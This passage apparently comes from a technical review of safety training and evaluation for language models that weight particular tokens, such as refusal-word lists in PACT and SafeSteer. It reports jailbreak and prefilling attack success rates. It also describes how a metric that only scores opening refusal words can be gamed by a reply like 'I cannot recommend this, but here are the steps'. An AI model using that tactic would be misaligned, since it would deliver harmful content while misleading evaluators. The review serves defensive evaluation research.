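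| Plus a gradual reduction of that last part later in the reply | 13.5% | 5.8% |

The largest improvement on HarmBench came from the predictions made without the question. Wang and colleagues did not combine those predictions with a penalty on all words, so the word list may not be necessary. Safety also stayed fairly stable when they lengthened the list from 50 words to 1,600.

### SafeSteer: distilling refusals through 50 words

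In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) used a word list to make chat models safer without reducing their other abilities. They first built a teacher by adding a "refusal direction" to a model's activations, which made it refuse almost everything, including a question about cleaning a showerhead.

To choose the words, they collected the first five to seven tokens of eight teacher refusals for each of 160 harmless requests. At every position, the 200 words with the highest log ratio between the teacher's and the original model's probabilities each got one vote. The 50 words with the most votes formed the list. Voting limits the influence of a single extreme ratio.

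The student then wrote its own replies to 100 harmful requests and learned from the teacher's probabilities for the listed words only. The table gives average attack success on seven safety benchmarks, with average scores on five general benchmarks in brackets.

| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.87% (71.7) | 4.59% (68.9) | 5.26% (63.6) | 3.75% (63.6) |
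| MoCAN | 1.13% (69.4) | 4.92% (68.4) | 2.74% (57.8) | 3.64% (62.7) |
| BFPO | 1.14% (71.5) | 3.75% (69.5) | 5.34% (63.1) | 2.49% (63.0) |
| SafeSteer | 0.91% (71.4) | 1.60% (69.2) | 4.06% (62.9) | 3.54% (63.2) |

MoCAN and BFPO were the strongest of five rival methods on safety, and both used far more training data. Li and colleagues give SafeSteer's average for Qwen2.5-7B as 1.48%, but the seven individual rates they report average 1.60%.

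SafeSteer clearly helped the Qwen models, but it barely changed Llama-3-8B. Its effect on other abilities depends on the sampling temperature. At temperature 1, Llama-3.2-3B's general score fell from 60.1 to 55.6.

Li and colleagues found that restricting the loss to the listed words gave maths and coding scores 0.4 to 3.9 points higher at temperature 0 than applying it to the whole vocabulary. They report no attack success rate for the whole-vocabulary version, so it is unclear whether the restriction also makes the model less safe.

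### Why "I" and "and" are on the lists

PACT's ten highest-ranked words for Qwen2.5-7B include "I", "or", "can" and a comma. For Gemma-2-9B they include "and", "is" and "your". Such words occur in almost any text, so they probably carry little information about safety by themselves.

The selection rule favours common words because it scores each word by the difference in its probability. A rise from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 0.4 to a word's score, while a rise from 0.0001 to 0.05 adds only about 0.05, even though the second word has become 500 times as likely. SafeSteer uses log ratios, which favour the second word. When Li and colleagues used only the first token of each refusal, their list contained words such as "I" and "Sorry". When they used seven tokens, words such as "illegal" and "unethical" ranked highest.

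PACT's score also averages over positions, so a large change at one position can produce the same score as small changes at many. In a 100-token refusal, a rise of 0.85 at the first token adds 0.0085 to a word's score, as does a rise of 0.01 at each of 85 positions. The word "I" may be on the list because of a large rise at one position, while "and" may be there because of small rises at many.

In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of a word from the effect of its position. They took 500 replies that Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model, gave to harmful requests. At each token, they computed the KL divergence, averaged over both directions, between the model and a copy of it instructed to refuse. The divergence was highest in the first ten tokens and faded after about 30.

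For each word, they then split the average divergence into two parts:

$$\bar D(v) = \frac{1}{n_v}\sum_{i:\,y_i = v} \bar D_{t_i} + \text{excess}(v)$$

Here $n_v$ is the number of times the word occurs, $t_i$ is the position of occurrence $i$, and $\bar D_t$ is the average divergence of all tokens at position $t$. Suppose "Sure" has an average divergence of 7 and occurs only at the first position, where the average over all tokens is 3. Its position then accounts for 3 of the 7, and the excess is 4.

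The ten words with the highest divergence included "Here", "Sure", "Certainly" and formatting marks. Most of their divergence was excess, so position alone doesn't explain their scores. But picking the ten highest favours words with a large excess, and some may have occurred as few as 15 times. Fu and colleagues also studied words in replies to harmful requests, whereas PACT and SafeSteer rank words in refusals. Position could account for much more of the score for "I", which opens most refusals.

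PACT's results suggest that its word list captures little beyond position. When PACT used the list and weights but not the predictions made without the question, attack success on the news task was 51.5% on HarmBench and 18.9% on StrongREJECT. For constrained SFT, which has no word list, the rates were 45.5% and 16.9%.

Moving the same words to different places shows the effect of position more directly. A diffusion language model can fill in a reply around a phrase placed anywhere in it. *Beyond Token Positions* put "I'm sorry, I can't help you." into replies from the base model LLaDA-8B. Attack success fell from 86% to 8% with the phrase at the start, but only to 42% with it three-quarters of the way through. Both the words and their position matter, so a weight for each word at each position would be better than one weight per word.

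### Testing the argument for reweighting

The argument for using a weighted score in evaluation has four premises:

1. A few tokens settle or reveal the outcome.
2. A test can find them.
3. Weights chosen on one set of texts also work on others.
4. The weighted score predicts the outcome better than a plain mean does.

To test whether a few tokens determine refusals, Wang and colleagues changed the probabilities of their 50 safety tokens in Qwen2.5-7B. Adding 5 to these tokens' logits, which multiplies their odds against other tokens by about 150, cut attack success from 33.5% to 0.5%. Doing the same to 50 random tokens resulted in 35.0%. Banning the safety tokens raised attack success to 41.5%, compared with 34.0% for banning random tokens.

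Raising the words' probabilities is evidently enough to prevent most unsafe replies, but the words are not necessary, since 58.5% of replies were still safe without them. The random words are a weak control because most words in a vocabulary of about 150,000 are rare, so changing 50 of them does little. Fifty words as common as the original ones would be a fairer comparison. Some of the "safe" replies may also have been nonsense, because the attack success rate does not measure whether a reply makes sense.

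A fixed word list cannot identify the right tokens, because the same word can be critical in one place and harmless in another. *GAW-PO* (2026), which learns token weights for preference training, gave "acid" a low weight where it was correct and a high weight where it was wrong. It also gave the mark that opens a code block a high weight only where the prompt had forbidden it.

Weights transfer better to new prompts than to new models. Wang and colleagues selected the words for PACT using one set of harmful questions, and the method also worked on three other benchmarks. But they made a new list for each model. The top ten words for the two Llama models have eight in common, while the top tens for Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 share only "I" and "cannot". Weights can transfer even less well to a new task. On maths solutions, LongPPL predicted results less well than plain perplexity did.

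Whether reweighting improves prediction depends on what the plain mean misses. LongPPL did far better than plain perplexity on long documents, but *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) describes a case where plain perplexity also worked well on them. All the models were versions of Llama-2-7B that differed only in how developers extended them to longer texts. Models this similar probably have few unrelated differences that could hide the relevant one.

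A score based on refusal words can also fail if it measures the wrong thing about them. *Beyond Token Positions* checked whether a refusal word was ever the top candidate of LLaDA, a diffusion model, near the start of a reply. This happened in 98% of LLaDA's unsafe replies and all of its safe ones, so the measure hardly separates them. The model actually wrote a refusal word in 4% of the unsafe replies and 98% of the safe ones.

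### When the tested model picks the tokens

A model that helps choose the tokens can influence its own score. This is why LongPPL stopped separating good models from bad when each model chose its own key tokens. Weights based on surprise have the same problem in an evaluation, because each model would be scored on a different mix of tokens.

SafeSteer gives a more dramatic example from training. When Li and colleagues chose tokens from Llama-3-8B's own replies instead of the teacher's refusals, they got mostly paragraph breaks. Training on these tokens raised attack success on one benchmark from 1% to 75%. One possible explanation is that the replies contained almost no refusals to learn from, because the requests were harmless and the original model refuses fewer than 2% of such requests. This is simpler than Li and colleagues' explanation, which is that the model's safety training was shallow.

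Using a separate model to choose the tokens avoids this circularity. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* used Llama-3.1-8B to mark the key tokens once, then mapped the marked characters onto each tested model's tokens.

The data used to choose the positions must also be separate from the data used to compare the models. Suppose two models are equally good, and their losses on 1,000 tokens differ only by noise with a standard deviation of 1. On the ten tokens that most favour one model, the average difference will be about 2.7, but the expected difference on new text is zero.

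### Failures at tokens with no weight

Giving a token zero weight hides any failure on that token. If an evaluator scores only the dose in replies about methotrexate, a model that names the wrong drug but gives the right dose gets a perfect score. With small positive weights on the other tokens, the mistake would lower the score at least slightly.

SafeSteer's loss can be lowest when the student gives most of its probability to unlisted words. The loss adds up $p_s \log(p_s/p_t)$ over the listed words, where $p_s$ is the student's probability and $p_t$ the teacher's. Over the whole vocabulary, this sum would be lowest when the two match, but over the listed words alone it is lowest when $p_s = p_t/e$, or about 37% of the teacher's value. If the teacher gives the listed words a total probability of 0.95, the loss is lowest when the student gives them 0.35, which leaves 0.65 for any other words,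 including "Sure".

A defence that concentrates on openings may also be weaker against attacks that work in other ways. Fu and colleagues trained each model to match a copy of itself that had instructions to refuse, using the divergence between the two at every token of the model's own replies. This needs no word list, because tokens on which the two versions agree add little to the loss. They compared it with ThinkSafe, which trains on the model's own safe replies with an ordinary loss. Their method did better on all five models against attacks that supply the first words of a harmful reply. But PAIR, in which an attacking model keeps revising its prompt, succeeded more often against their method than against ThinkSafe on three of the five.

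### When the weights are known

Once developers know which tokens a metric scores, they can improve the model's score on those tokens without making the model safer. If the metric covers only the opening "I cannot", a model could get full marks by writing "I cannot recommend this, but here are the steps".

In a related test, Wang and colleagues added "I'm sorry, I can't help you." to the start of adversarial examples in the fine-tuning data. PACT mostly held up, although attack success on HarmBench rose from 1.5% to 5.5%. The test used one fixed sentence and did not optimise against PACT's word list, so it is only weak evidence about a developer or attacker who knows the weights.

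Keeping the test positions secret and changing them regularly would make gaming harder. Judging whole replies is a stronger safeguard, because the judge can see what follows the refusal.

### A worked evaluation

Suppose a hospital wants to compare two chatbots on questions about drug doses. It could proceed as follows:

1. **Choose the outcome.** A pharmacist reads each complete reply and decides whether a patient who followed it would take a dangerous dose.
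2. **Find candidate positions on separate data.** Using 200 practice questions, the evaluators compare safe and dangerous replies. They settle on a rule that selects the amount, the unit and the frequency in each dosing instruction.
3. **Confirm the positions by intervention.** They replace each selected word with a plausible alternative, let the chatbot finish the reply, and ask the pharmacist whether the verdict has changed. They do the same with equally common words at similar positions. If the verdict changes about as often for both groups, the rule has failed.
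4. **Fix the rule and score new text.** They measure each chatbot's loss on correct replies to 300 new questions, because a model's own replies can hide confident mistakes.
5. **Check against whole replies.** Each chatbot writes ten replies to every new question, and the pharmacist judges them without knowing which chatbot wrote them.

Suppose the correct replies have 100 tokens each, three of them critical, and the results are these:

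| | Model J | Model K |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss, all tokens | 0.413 | 0.405 |
| Mean loss, critical tokens | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| 99th percentile of loss | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Dangerous replies | 1.5% | 9% |
| Questions with at least one dangerous reply | 6% | 31% |

K scores slightly better than J on the plain mean, but J scores better on every other measure. The problem can show up at the 99th percentile because critical tokens make up 3% of the text. If they made up only 0.5%, the problem could be hidden at that percentile, and the evaluators would need a more extreme one.

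The difference of 1.0 on critical tokens is also far larger than its standard error. There are 900 critical tokens, but the differences in loss within a reply are correlated. If the correlation is 0.5, the effective sample size is 450, and a standard deviation of 1.5 gives a standard error of 0.07.

The last two rows are both useful because a low average can hide many weak points. In Fu and colleagues' tests of Qwen3-8B with their method, human-written attack prompts succeeded in 0.7% of attempts, but at least one of them worked for 61.6% of the harmful behaviours.

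If the critical-token score and the pharmacist's judgements disagree, the hospital should rely on the judgements and check the dangerous replies for positions that the rule missed. The evaluators should then test any revised rule on new questions, because they used the old ones to choose it.
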